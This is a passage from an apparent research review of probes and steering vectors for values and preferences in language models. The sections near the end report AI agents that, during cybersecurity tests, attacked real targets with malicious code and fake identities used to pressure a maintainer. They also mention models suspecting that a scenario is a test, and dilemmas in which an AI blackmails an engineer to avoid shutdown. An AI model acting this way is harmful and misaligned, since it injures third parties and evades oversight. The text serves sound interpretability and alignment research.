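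The probe may also be detecting something simpler than kindness, such as length. If the cruel stories are longer, the model's vectors probably encode that, so researchers should check how well length alone predicts the labels. A stricter test is to try predicting the labels from word counts, or from the vectors that a separate text encoder produces for the same stories. If the encoder's vectors work just as well, the labels are easy to infer from the text, and the probe's 85% accuracy is little evidence about the model under study. Kwon ran a comparison of this kind in experiments on whether a writer wants praise or criticism. Word counts predicted implied intent with 65% accuracy, compared with 87–95% for the probes.

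Hewitt and Liang's random-label control works best when the labels apply to single words. They gave each word a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so a probe could score well only by memorising each word's label. Whole stories don't recur the way words do, so a probe trained on random labels should score about 50% on new stories. A higher score would mean that information about the test stories had leaked into the training data.

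A probe can also detect a story's topic instead of its cruelty. If most of the cruel stories involve animals, the probe may learn to detect animals. Testing it on stories set in offices would expose this.

None of these controls shows when the model acquired the information. Assistant models are trained on human ratings, so a probe that predicts ratings from an assistant's vectors may be detecting the result of that training. Testing a claim about pretraining therefore requires probing a base model. Ideally, researchers would run the same probe on the same texts before and after post-training, which would also show how much post-training adds.

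### Pleasant and unpleasant scenarios

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) tested whether embeddings contain information about wellbeing, using pairs of scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements. In one pair, someone buys a new toothbrush, and the bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums. The labels are human judgements of which scenario a typical person from the US would find more pleasant.

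For each pair of scenarios, they computed the difference between two vectors. In some versions, they first put both scenarios into a sentence such as "S is more pleasant than T" and its reverse. They then applied principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most, and used the labels only to decide which end of that direction counted as pleasant.

The best result was 73.7%, with OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-ada-002. BERT-large, an older language model, scored 74.6% after fine-tuning on the whole ETHICS training set. When Freire and colleagues embedded each scenario separately, the best result fell to 68.4%.

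A probe that can only choose between a direction and its opposite can contribute almost nothing to the answer, so this result is good evidence that the information was in the embeddings. Freire and colleagues reported the best of many combinations of models and prompts, but with about 5,000 test pairs, picking the luckiest combination would add only a point or two to the accuracy.

They conclude that language models learn about wellbeing "purely from self-supervised learning", but they do not say how OpenAI trained the embedding model. Developers usually train such models to place texts with similar meanings close together, often after training them on text prediction. If the similar texts were neighbouring passages from the same document, the training would still be self-supervised, but Tosh and colleagues' theorem about half-documents would be more relevant than the theorems about next-word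 prediction. If people had labelled the texts as similar, it would not be purely self-supervised. The result therefore doesn't show what next-word prediction produces on its own.

Pleasantness is also close to sentiment, which is the easiest case for the theory. A word like "hurt" is often enough to identify the answer, and Freire and colleagues report no baseline that only counts such words.

### Three mistakes in one study

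Kirin has published three versions of a study of reply preferences, and the corrections show how easily a probe can appear to succeed. The study uses HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies. Its main model is Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a post-trained model that runs the same layers four times for every token.

In the first version, a small nonlinear network picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time, but Kirin had always shown it the preferred reply first. When Kirin repeated the test, the network was right 94.9% of the time in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. In three quarters of the pairs, it picked whichever reply came first. Averaging its outputs for each pair over both orders gives an accuracy of 64.7%.

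The first version also reported 84.5% for a linear probe that read the difference Δ between the vectors for the preferred and rejected replies. Each pair supplied two examples, Δ with one label and −Δ with the other. Kirin had split these examples at random between training and testing, so the test set contained negated copies of training examples. A linear probe with no constant term gives Δ and −Δ opposite scores, so if it has fitted one, it also classifies the other correctly.

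A similar leak made another probe score far below chance. This probe labelled single replies as preferred or rejected, and for 74% of its test replies, the training data included the partner reply from the same conversation. Partners have opposite labels, so the probe tended to predict the partner's label and was right only 21.75% of the time. Kirin originally took the low score as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between two replies instead of as a property of each.

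A linear probe can't test that idea, because scoring the difference between two replies gives the same result as scoring each reply and subtracting (w·(h₁ − h₂) = w·h₁ − w·h₂). Kirin therefore compared two small nonlinear networks. The one that read both replies together reached 65.6%, and the one that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%. The difference is too uncertain to settle the question.

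The third mistake lowered the results. The second version of the study cut conversations off after 384 tokens, which removed some replies and made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical. Another 34 were already identical, and the scoring rule counted all 649 as errors.

With all three mistakes corrected, the linear probe identifies 61.5% of the preferred replies in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. A baseline that uses only the replies' length and the size of their vectors scores 52.9%, so the probe picks up some information beyond these two features, but not much.

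Kirin tested the base model only in the second version, with the conversations cut off. The base model scored 55.5%, compared with 56.5% for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking and 57.0% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. Only the gap between the base model and the reinforcement learning version is statistically significant. The 649 identical pairs should have lowered all three scores equally. Giving each of these pairs half a point, which is what guessing would earn, adds 4.1 percentage points and puts the base model at about 59.6%. On this estimate, most of what the probe can detect was already there after pretraining.

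### The same models before and after

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, made a more complete comparison. They trained linear probes on pretrained models from three families, before and after preference training, using three datasets of preferred and rejected replies. Each table entry gives the percentage of new pairs the probe got right before and after post-training.

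| Model | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2 → 57.7 | 77.7 → 79.4 | 62.6 → 62.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5 → 61.0 | 79.0 → 80.4 | 60.2 → 62.3 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7 → 59.4 | 75.3 → 76.3 | 62.1 → 60.0 |

No score changes by more than 2.1 points, and the reported margins of error are between 1.5 and 4.0 points. The average of all nine scores rises from 66.0% to 66.6%. For these models and datasets, pretraining therefore seems to account for nearly everything a linear probe can detect about preferred replies. However, the probes worked best in the middle and later layers, and the main theorems cover only the final vector.

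A base model might have seen Nectar's ratings in its pretraining text. To check, Galatolo and Beloucif also probed Llama 2, which Meta released four months before Nectar appeared. The probe still reached 78.3%, so memorised ratings can't explain that model's result.

People chose the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, but AI models rated the replies in Nectar and UltraFeedback. The highest scores in the table therefore show that a base model's vectors predict another AI model's judgements. Some of the success on Nectar may also come from the length of the replies. Galatolo and Beloucif found that the probes' errors there tended to involve replies of different lengths, and they don't report a baseline that uses only length.

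They argue that the probes are close to the limit on HH-RLHF because two annotators agree on only about 63% of its pairs. But a probe can predict one annotator's choices more accurately than that. Suppose every pair has a better reply, and each annotator picks it 75.5% of the time. Two annotators then agree on 0.755² + 0.245² = 63% of pairs, but a probe that always found the better reply would match an annotator's choice 75.5% of the time. The limit would fall to 63% only if people agreed perfectly on about a quarter of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. Kirin's nonlinear networks score slightly above 63% on this dataset, so the linear probes probably miss some information.

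Galatolo and Beloucif also measured the distance between the average vectors for preferred and rejected replies, and report a "very substantial separation" of 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations. If this were the distance along a single line, a simple threshold could classify at least 90% of the replies correctly. The probes do much worse, which suggests the measure adds up small differences over many coordinates. Such differences also arise by chance, so accuracy on new pairs is a safer guide. With 1,000 coordinates and 250 replies in each group, two groups chosen at random would lie about 2.8 standard deviations apart on a measure of this kind.

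A probe can sometimes read from a model's vectors which reply human raters prefer, even when the model's own answers don't reflect that preference. Galatolo and Beloucif asked the post-trained Qwen 3 0.6B which of two replies was better, and its answers were right about 50% of the time on all three datasets. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 89.9% on Nectar but 47.2% on HH-RLHF.

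Post-training may have a larger effect on less typical preferences. In PRISM, a study of people from 75 countries, the average vectors for preferred and rejected replies were clearly separate in a pretrained Llama model, but much of this separation disappeared after post-training. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that alignment erases the structure of preferences that differ from those it targets. That is possible, but their evidence is the distance between two averages. If that distance and the spread of the vectors around each average both halved, a linear probe would work just as well as before. The paper does not report the corresponding probe accuracies for PRISM, which would settle this.

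### A gap of twenty points

Sinha and colleagues report much higher accuracies on UltraFeedback. They started with the public, already post-trained version of Llama 3.2 3B, and their probe of that model identified the preferred reply 84.4% of the time. Galatolo and Beloucif's probe reached 62.3% on the same dataset with a post-trained version of the same model.

Some of the gap may come from the amount of training data, since Sinha and colleagues used 10,000 pairs and Galatolo and Beloucif used 500. But their method also resembles the one behind Kirin's incorrect 84.5%. They turned each pair into two examples, Δ and −Δ, and used five-fold cross-validation, which trains the probe on four fifths of the examples and tests it on the rest. The paper does not mention keeping the two examples from a pair together. If the division was random, about 80% of the test examples had their mirror image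 in the training data. A probe that fits 90% of its training examples but gets only 60% of new pairs right would then score

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

This doesn't prove there was a leak. Repeating the experiment with a randomly chosen "preferred" reply in each pair would test for one, because without a leak the score should fall to 50%.

The paper's main finding concerns the differences between the six methods of preference training.

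| Model state | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| After KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| After GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| After DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| After ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |

The other two methods, PPO and SimPO, changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Sinha and colleagues conclude that some methods make preferences easier to read while others distort or weaken the existing representation.

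The gains after KTO and GRPO are hard to interpret, even if nothing leaked between mirror images. The researchers trained and probed the models on UltraFeedback, so the probes may have detected traces of the training labels. A test on a different dataset would show whether the models had learned something more general about which replies people prefer.

ORPO training badly damaged Llama, whose average score on a test of conversation fell from 6.33 to 2.12, but the probe's accuracy fell by only 5.8 points. If the accuracy is genuine, a model can retain information about which replies raters prefer after it has largely stopped writing good replies.

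### Probes for named values

The word "preferred" can cover many qualities of a reply, such as accuracy, politeness and length. Other studies probe for particular values.

In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave models short scenarios with two defensible courses of action. Half contrast obedience with emancipation, and half sacred with secular values. The team then trained probes on four post-trained models, using 60 scenarios for each model and contrast. The labels appear to be the model's own choices, as a test for valuations requires. The table gives the probe's accuracy, with the majority-class baseline in brackets.

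| Model | Obedient or emancipative | Sacred or secular |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.7% (90.0%) | 93.3% (63.3%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.3% (51.7%) | 71.7% (55.0%) |
| A-vibe | 78.3% (55.0%) | 71.7% (51.7%) |
| T-lite | 95.0% (63.3%) | 93.3% (53.3%) |

The highest accuracy in the table, 58 of 60 scenarios for the Gemma probe, is the least informative. Gemma gave the same kind of answer so often that always guessing that kind of answer gets 54 right.

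Didenko and colleagues also chose the best layer using the same scenarios on which they report accuracy, which can inflate that accuracy when there are so few examples. If the 36 layers of Qwen3 8B each gave an independent guess with a true accuracy of 51.7%, the best of them would typically score about 65% by luck. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it could account for much of Qwen3's 68.3%, though not for T-lite's results.

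T-lite's probe may still be detecting the model's upcoming answer rather than a value. In these experiments, a model answers by naming one of two options, A or B. By the softmax formula, the log-odds of B over A are a weighted sum of the final vector's coordinates, so a probe on that vector can predict the answer whatever the question is about. Most of the layers where probes performed best were late in the network, where this explanation is most plausible.

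The order of the options makes the problem worse. Didenko and colleagues kept the order fixed, and in the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify the emancipative or secular option, that option came second 129 times. A probe that only detected "about to choose the second option" would therefore match most of the labels. The evidence would be much stronger if the researchers swapped the options and the probe still tracked the value rather than the position.

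Didenko and colleagues also compared value directions across models. Most of the directions they could compare directly were nearly perpendicular. Two models with identical predictions can use different coordinates, so this doesn't show that the models represent the values differently. The paper cites a more telling earlier result from Shen and colleagues, who compared the weight a probe gave to a value with the model's own ratings of related actions. The correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.3, and some were negative.

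*BACH-V* reports probes for ten values, including equality, courage, curiosity and patriotism, in six post-trained models. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences containing the value's name and 400 unrelated sentences. A language model then explained each sentence, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for how strongly it related to the value. The researchers trained the probes to predict these scores, using no human labels.

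The study usefully tests whether its probes transfer to other kinds of text. Probes trained on abstract explanations also responded to stories about concrete events and to the reasoning behind decisions. For example, a story about children who find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it should activate the curiosity probe, even if it never uses the word "curiosity". Across all six models, probes generally gave higher scores to texts about their own value than to texts about the other nine values.

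So the probes don't just detect the name of a value, but they might still detect words that often accompany it, such as "discovered" and "deciphering". A text encoder, or even a list of word associations, might rank the stories similarly, and the main results include no such baseline. Hewitt and Liang's control would also suit this study well, because its labels apply to single words. However, the probes worked better in the middle layers than in the earliest ones, which suggests that they rely partly on how the model combines words in context.

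Three newer AI models rated the same stories, and their ratings agreed closely with the probes. This supports the claim that the probed models encode a widely shared idea of what curiosity looks like. It is evidence of knowledge about a value, but because all six models had been through post-training, it doesn't show where that knowledge came from.

### Common values and hidden ones

Under the rule that training favours common and useful directions, probes should find approval more easily than a rare moral distinction or a concealed motive. Some results fit this. Freire and colleagues used a single direction to identify pleasantness, which words often mark directly, with 73.7% accuracy. Galatolo and Beloucif probed for positive and negative sentiment in posts in African languages. Accuracy was above 70% in most languages and reached 84% in Mozambican Portuguese, but was only 58–60% in Amharic.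 They attribute the low score to Amharic's different writing system, though the models may also have seen much less Amharic in pretraining.

Comparing accuracies across datasets can mislead, however, because some labels are much noisier than others. Take the earlier example in which each annotator picks the better reply 75.5% of the time, and suppose a probe finds the better reply 72.5% of the time. It will match the annotators' choices in

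0.725 × 0.755 + 0.275 × 0.245 = 61.5%

of pairs, which is what Kirin's linear probe scored. Reply preferences could therefore be almost as easy to read as pleasantness, with the difference coming mainly from disagreement among the annotators.

These studies also don't vary the properties that matter to the theory. None measures how often a value appears in pretraining text or compares openly expressed values with concealed ones. Kwon's probes detected intentions in base models, but every message in that study expressed the intention it was labeled with.

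A direct test could use a model with public pretraining data, as Merullo and colleagues did for facts. Researchers could choose several moral distinctions, such as praise versus blame and lying versus misleading with a true statement, and estimate how often each one matters in the data. They would need the same number of examples of each, with similar lengths and annotator agreement. If the theory is right, the common distinctions should be easier to read in the base model and become readable earlier in pretraining.

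Concealed aims need a different test, because no probe can recover an aim that the text gives no evidence of. A story could first reveal that David wants Linda's job, then quote his entire polite letter about her. Researchers could probe for his aim at every word. If the final vector keeps only what the model needs to predict the next word, a probe on that vector should do worse during the letter and improve when the narrator returns to David's plans. If earlier layers store the aim for later use, probes on those layers should still find it throughout the letter.

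## From a represented value to behaviour

A probe might detect David's aim at every word of his polite letter about Linda, even though the aim changes none of those words. The model would then have stored the aim without using it at that point. Values could be stored the same way, so a model whose vectors separate cruel acts from kind ones may still choose its actions without regard to cruelty, and even a perfect probe can't rule this out.

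### Readable but unused

Whether a value affects behaviour depends on what the later layers do with it. If we add a small vector v to a middle-layer vector h, the logits change by approximately Jv, where the Jacobian J is a matrix that gives the effect of each coordinate of h on each logit. If Jv is zero, the output barely changes, even if a probe can read the value accurately along v.

Suppose a model represents a story as a vector with two coordinates. The first tracks whether the act was cruel, and the second tracks whether the narrator's tone is harsh. The average vector is (1, 0.6) for cruel stories and (−1, −0.6) for kind ones. Later layers don't use the first coordinate, and the log-odds of a harsh next word over a mild one are twice the second coordinate.

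A probe can read cruelty from the first coordinate, but adding (1, 0) has no effect on the next word. A researcher who steers with the difference between the averages will add (2, 1.2) instead, which raises the probability of the harsh word in a neutral story from 50% to 92%. The whole increase comes from tone, the second coordinate, even though the model's recognition of cruelty seems to control its words.

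A successful steering experiment shows that something along the added vector affects the output, which a probe can't show. It doesn't show that the labelled concept is responsible, or that the model needs this direction for its normal behaviour. Testing whether the model needs the direction requires removing it.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work in which a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour. We would expect this from the example, since the cruelty coordinate has no such connections.

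### Fitting utilities to choices

A test for valuations needs labels that come from the model's own choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected such labels by describing two states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asking the model which it would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

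They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model prefers x 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, the figure falls to 69%.

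Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of utilities. If a model usually prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, tea would need a higher mean utility than itself, which is impossible. The quality of the fit therefore measures how coherent the choices are.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the preferences of 23 models over 500 outcomes. Larger models had more coherent preferences, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers also fitted utilities to each model's choices, and linear probes could predict these utilities from the model's internal vectors. In larger models, the probes' predictions explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

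The preferences also carried over to open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. On these questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

A model's choices can conflict with its stated values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

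The coherence of a model's choices doesn't show how it makes them. The model could rank outcomes by how favourable they are to it, or it could predict what a helpful assistant would answer. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the utilities of larger models resemble one another because their pretraining data overlaps, but similar post-training could have the same effect. They also used probes only to read utilities, and didn't test whether changing the internal state would change the choices.

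### A preference vector

Gilg and colleagues ran this test with tasks that a model can carry out. They drew 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, and each model chose which one to complete. They then fitted a utility for each task from these choices.

They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's vector at the end of a message containing only that task. They used 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. The correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen. On topics absent from the probe's training data, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. A probe trained on the vectors of a separate text encoder did worse, so the content of the tasks probably doesn't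 explain all the accuracy.

The probe's weights form the "preference vector". To test whether it tracks changes in preference, the researchers added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese". For tasks about the targeted subjects, changes in the probe's scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In a harder test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give the character a new interest or dislike. Out of 50 tasks, the one matching that sentence ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

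Gilg and colleagues tested steering on 150 new pairs of tasks. At layer 23 of Gemma, they added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. The vector they added or subtracted was at most 6% as long as a typical internal vector. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when they subtracted the vector from it and about 99% of the time when they added it. A random vector of the same length had no effect. They chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, but this can't account for such a large effect.

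On Gemma, the vector therefore meets all three conditions for an evaluation.

On Qwen, the vector fails the causal condition. The probe read preferences very accurately, but steering along the same direction moved choices by at most 6 percentage points at a strength that moved Gemma's by 94. Steering up to 40 times as strongly never moved them by more than 17 points. This was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen may be harder to steer because it sends each token through only some of its subnetworks.

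### What removing the vector does

Gemma's usual choices don't seem to depend on the vector. Deleting the vector's direction at every token in the tested layers left 98–99% of choices unchanged, whereas deleting a random direction left 75–96% unchanged.

Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model's choice depends on many directions, so deleting one of them has little effect, while deleting a random direction disturbs several. That would explain the first result better than the second. Gemma's vectors have 5,376 coordinates, so deleting a random direction usually removes only about 1% of a vector's length. Surprisingly, this sometimes changes a quarter of the choices.

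Other directions also contain information about preferences. When the researchers deleted the preference vector and trained a new probe, it predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but poorly on new ones. The original vector therefore seems to be the main direction that generalises, even though the model can choose without it.

In a further experiment, the researchers ran Gemma on the same two tasks in opposite orders, then copied the vectors at the end of the user's message from one run to the other. This reversed Gemma's choice in 57% of cases. Copying a single layer worked best between layers 28 and 34, whereas steering the tasks themselves worked best between layers 17 and 26. These results are tentative evidence that Gemma evaluates the tasks first and then stores its choice at the end of the message.

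### Favourable to the active persona

Gilg and colleagues filled in a reply that carried out each task and read the vector at the end of the reply. With the default assistant, harmful tasks scored an average of 4.52 points lower than matched harmless tasks. Someone who saw only the default assistant's results could call the vector a direction for goodness.

With an added prompt describing an evil character who enjoys suffering, harmful tasks now scored 1.15 points higher than harmless ones. The text-encoder probe, which received the same conversations, still scored harmful tasks lower, but the difference shrank from 3.23 to 1.01.

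If the vector tracked moral goodness, or the assistant's preferences no matter who was speaking, harmful tasks should have kept their lower scores. We would expect a reversal if it tracked how favourable a task is to the active persona.

The probe's predictions for whole sets of tasks support the same conclusion. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so the predictions of a probe that only reproduced the assistant's preferences should have correlated negatively with the evil persona's utilities. The actual probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with them.

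Steering with the same vector also worked under six prompted personas, moving choices from about 5% to 95% on average. It could make the evil persona choose helpful tasks, which counts against the idea that the vector only makes the model follow its persona prompt. In open-ended conversations, adding the vector raised the evil persona's evilness rating from 3.14 to 4.9, while the assistant's rating stayed near the minimum of 1.

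The evidence for a shared representation is weaker than the steering results suggest. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, and the probes' predictions were still biased towards the persona they were trained on. The gap between harmful and harmless tasks reversed cleanly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen, it shrank without reversing. A reversal alone also doesn't prove that a direction is evaluative, because the text-encoder probe reversed its ranking of true and false statements under an instruction to lie.

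Whether personas share a representation may also depend on how the model acquires them. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen itself to behave like a sadist, probes barely transferred between the assistant and the sadist, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05. But a probe from a small Llama assistant did transfer to eleven versions that other researchers had trained to have particular characters.

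Both main models had been through post-training, so these experiments don't show that the preference vector originated in pretraining. Pretraining could have produced it, because representing what each character favours helps a base model predict what the character will do. In that case, post-training might only have selected a default character. Alternatively, post-training might have created the vector, or connected an existing representation to choices between tasks. Repeating the experiment on a base model, with characters introduced in ordinary stories, would help distinguish these possibilities.

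### Traits, emotions and agreement

Gilg and colleagues relate their result to several other directions that influence behaviour. Runjin Chen and colleagues extracted "persona vectors" for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and used them to predict and steer behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal vectors across stories about different emotions and found directions for 171 emotion concepts, which also influenced what the model wrote.

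An emotion direction may influence what a model writes without representing the model's own emotion. If researchers find a direction for fear using stories about frightened people, it may represent the fear of whichever character the model is writing about. Adding the direction would make the text more fearful whether it represented the character's fear or the model's own.

Lu and colleagues found a "Valence-Assent Axis" in another post-trained Qwen model. Steering along it changed the model's judgements of value, sentiment and truth. The preference vector may be a similar mixture, because it also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. It might therefore represent something like agreement, of which liking a task is one example.

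The meaning of such directions can change within a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model's features for properties such as factuality changed to fit the role it was playing. A probe trained on the default assistant may therefore be inaccurate for another persona.

### How reliably steering works

Steering results often look more consistent than they are, because researchers report the average effect. Suppose a steering vector raises the log-odds of an honest answer by 3 on 60% of questions and lowers them by 2 on the other 40%. The average effect is +1, even though the vector makes an honest answer less likely on 40% of questions.

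Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the effect of steering varied from question to question in two post-trained models. For each of 40 datasets, they steered with the average difference in activations between answers that showed a behaviour and answers that didn't, and measured how quickly the log-odds of the target answer rose as they steered more strongly. On several datasets, steering lowered those log-odds for almost half of the questions.

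Some of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. The researchers had balanced how often the target answer was A or B, but some vectors still worked better when it was A and others when it was B. Vectors also tended to work less well when the prompt was changed, though many still had the intended effect.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 datasets to study why steering is unreliable. Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the resulting vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that this separation predicts how well steering works across several model families, after controlling for major confounders.

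Values such as fairness may be hard to steer with a single vector, because the facts that make something unfair vary from case to case. The average difference between fair and unfair examples could be a poor steering vector even if the model detects unfairness every time.

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that steering at normal strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. Very strong steering almost always changed the measured answer, but it is not a good solution because it often made the model's text incoherent or off-topic.

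Resistance to steering can have different causes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the most common type of failure (30–90% of failures, depending on the model family) occurs when the prompt's internal vector points against the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt. In another 10–27% of failures, the model is so sensitive to small disturbances that steering has almost no useful effect.

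Tan and colleagues concluded that whether steering works depends mostly on the dataset, because the same datasets tended to be steerable in both of their models. The preference vector is an exception, because it controlled choices in Gemma but not in Qwen. Good separation in the data may therefore make steering more likely to work, but whether later layers respond to the direction still depends on the model.

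### Different vectors with the same effect

In the earlier example, where later layers used tone but ignored cruelty, adding (2, 1.2) raised the log-odds of a harsh word by 2.4. Adding (−2, 1.2) has the same effect, even though its first coordinate, which tracks cruelty, points towards kindness. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is −0.47. We therefore can't tell from the model's output which of them represents cruelty.

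Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this problem is general. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ to a steering vector v doesn't change its effect. The argument uses a linear approximation, which works best when the added vectors are small.

The proof leaves a gap, because J changes with the prompt. A direction that doesn't affect the output on one prompt might affect it on another, so there may be no v₀ that works for every prompt. At the final layer, the diversity condition from the identifiability theorems rules out such a v₀, because every direction then changes the probability of some token relative to another. Such a v₀ is more plausible in the middle layers, where researchers usually steer.

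Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on two small post-trained models and five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made little difference to classifiers' ratings of the output. They also compared each steering vector with the direction along which the vectors for the same prompts varied most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

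This comparison would be stronger if it first showed that each vector had a substantial effect, because two vectors that barely change the output will also have nearly equal effects. A direction of greatest variation can also point either way along its line, so its sign is arbitrary unless researchers use labels to choose it. Two effective vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 could have equal effects, as in the example, but when we see such a result we should check that steering worked at all.

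Braun compared steering vectors trained on prompts written in seven ways and found that they pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall, which is further evidence that a successful vector need not be unique. So even if steering along a direction changes honesty-related behaviour, that direction may not be the model's representation of honesty.

### An attack that the model called harmful

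In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, discovered that its cybersecurity tests had led to attacks on real targets. The tests involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). AI agents tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Incident Report*). It said the attacks failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

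Anthropic and the institute each published a follow-up investigation in October. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes rerunning the scenario with Mythos 5. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. But when the researchers asked it about attacking in a separate question, it often answered that doing so would be harmful.

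The model could produce the right moral judgement when asked. The replay alone doesn't show why that judgement failed to prevent the attacks. Asking a question changes the context, so the model may have worked out the harm only because someone asked. It may also have doubted that the target was real, even after being told it was. Or it may have represented the harm throughout the attack, but the representation influenced its actions too little to prevent the attack.

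Probes and steering could help distinguish these explanations. The table assumes reliable probes for harm and for whether the model treats the target as real, and a steering vector that strengthens the harm signal without changing anything else.

| Explanation | "Target is real" probe | "This causes harm" probe | Effect of a stronger harm signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that the target is real | Low | Low | Fewer attacks |
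| Doesn't work out the harm while acting | High | Low | Fewer attacks |
| Represents the harm but doesn't use it | High | High | No change |
| Gives more weight to completing the task | High | High | Fewer attacks |

These are strong assumptions, given how unreliable and ambiguous steering can be. The comparison still shows that the model's moral answer isn't enough, because all four explanations are compatible with it but suggest different changes to training.

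Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that the situation was a test. The lower attack rate might therefore reflect better values, or only suspicion about the scenario.

### Alignment by default

John Wentworth proposed in 2020 that ordinary AI training might produce a model with good values, even if nobody works out how to specify those values precisely. He called this "alignment by default" and gave it a probability of about 10%. The argument needs three premises: a predictive model learns human values, those values are easy to locate inside it, and later training makes the model act on them instead of on a proxy.

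People's values influence what they do, so a model that predicts people well must contain information about those values, even if it works by simulating every molecule in their bodies. For a language model, this argument applies only to values that leave traces in text. The model also learns the values of people who disagree with each other.

The molecular simulation contains a person's values, but in a form that nobody could readily find or use. Wentworth thinks values may also have a compact representation that is easy to find, as trees do. A tree is an enormously complicated collection of atoms, yet some neural networks represent "tree" with a single neuron or direction, because most of the details have no effect on anything far away. He gives a probability of about 70% that a broad class of predictive models contains a simple representation of values.

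Probes partly support this premise, since they can read several kinds of value from simple directions. But picking out the right one also requires distinguishing good conduct from what annotators would call good. Another difficulty is that the preference vector may represent what is favourable to the active persona, in which case training a model to pursue whatever scores highly on it would give different results under different personas.

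Wentworth hopes that later training will attach a model's behaviour to the human values it already represents, and not to a proxy such as human ratings. The ratings may be too noisy for the model to learn exactly how raters produce them, in which case it might be easier for the model to use its existing concept of human values.

For example, suppose raters make 20 systematic mistakes per 1,000 judgements. A set of 50 judgements would contain about one such mistake, so a model that judged the conduct itself would fit almost as well as one that predicted the raters. A set of 100,000 would contain about 2,000, and training would clearly favour predicting the raters. The data also has to be good enough to favour human values over other concepts, and Wentworth acknowledges that there may be no amount or quality of data that meets both requirements.

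He gives this last step a probability of 10–20%, assuming the model already has a simple representation of values. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, which is consistent with his overall estimate.

### How far alignment training generalises

Training that ties a model's behaviour to a value should improve its conduct even in situations unlike the training examples, while tying it to a narrow proxy should help mainly in similar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using fictional dilemmas in which an AI can pursue its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

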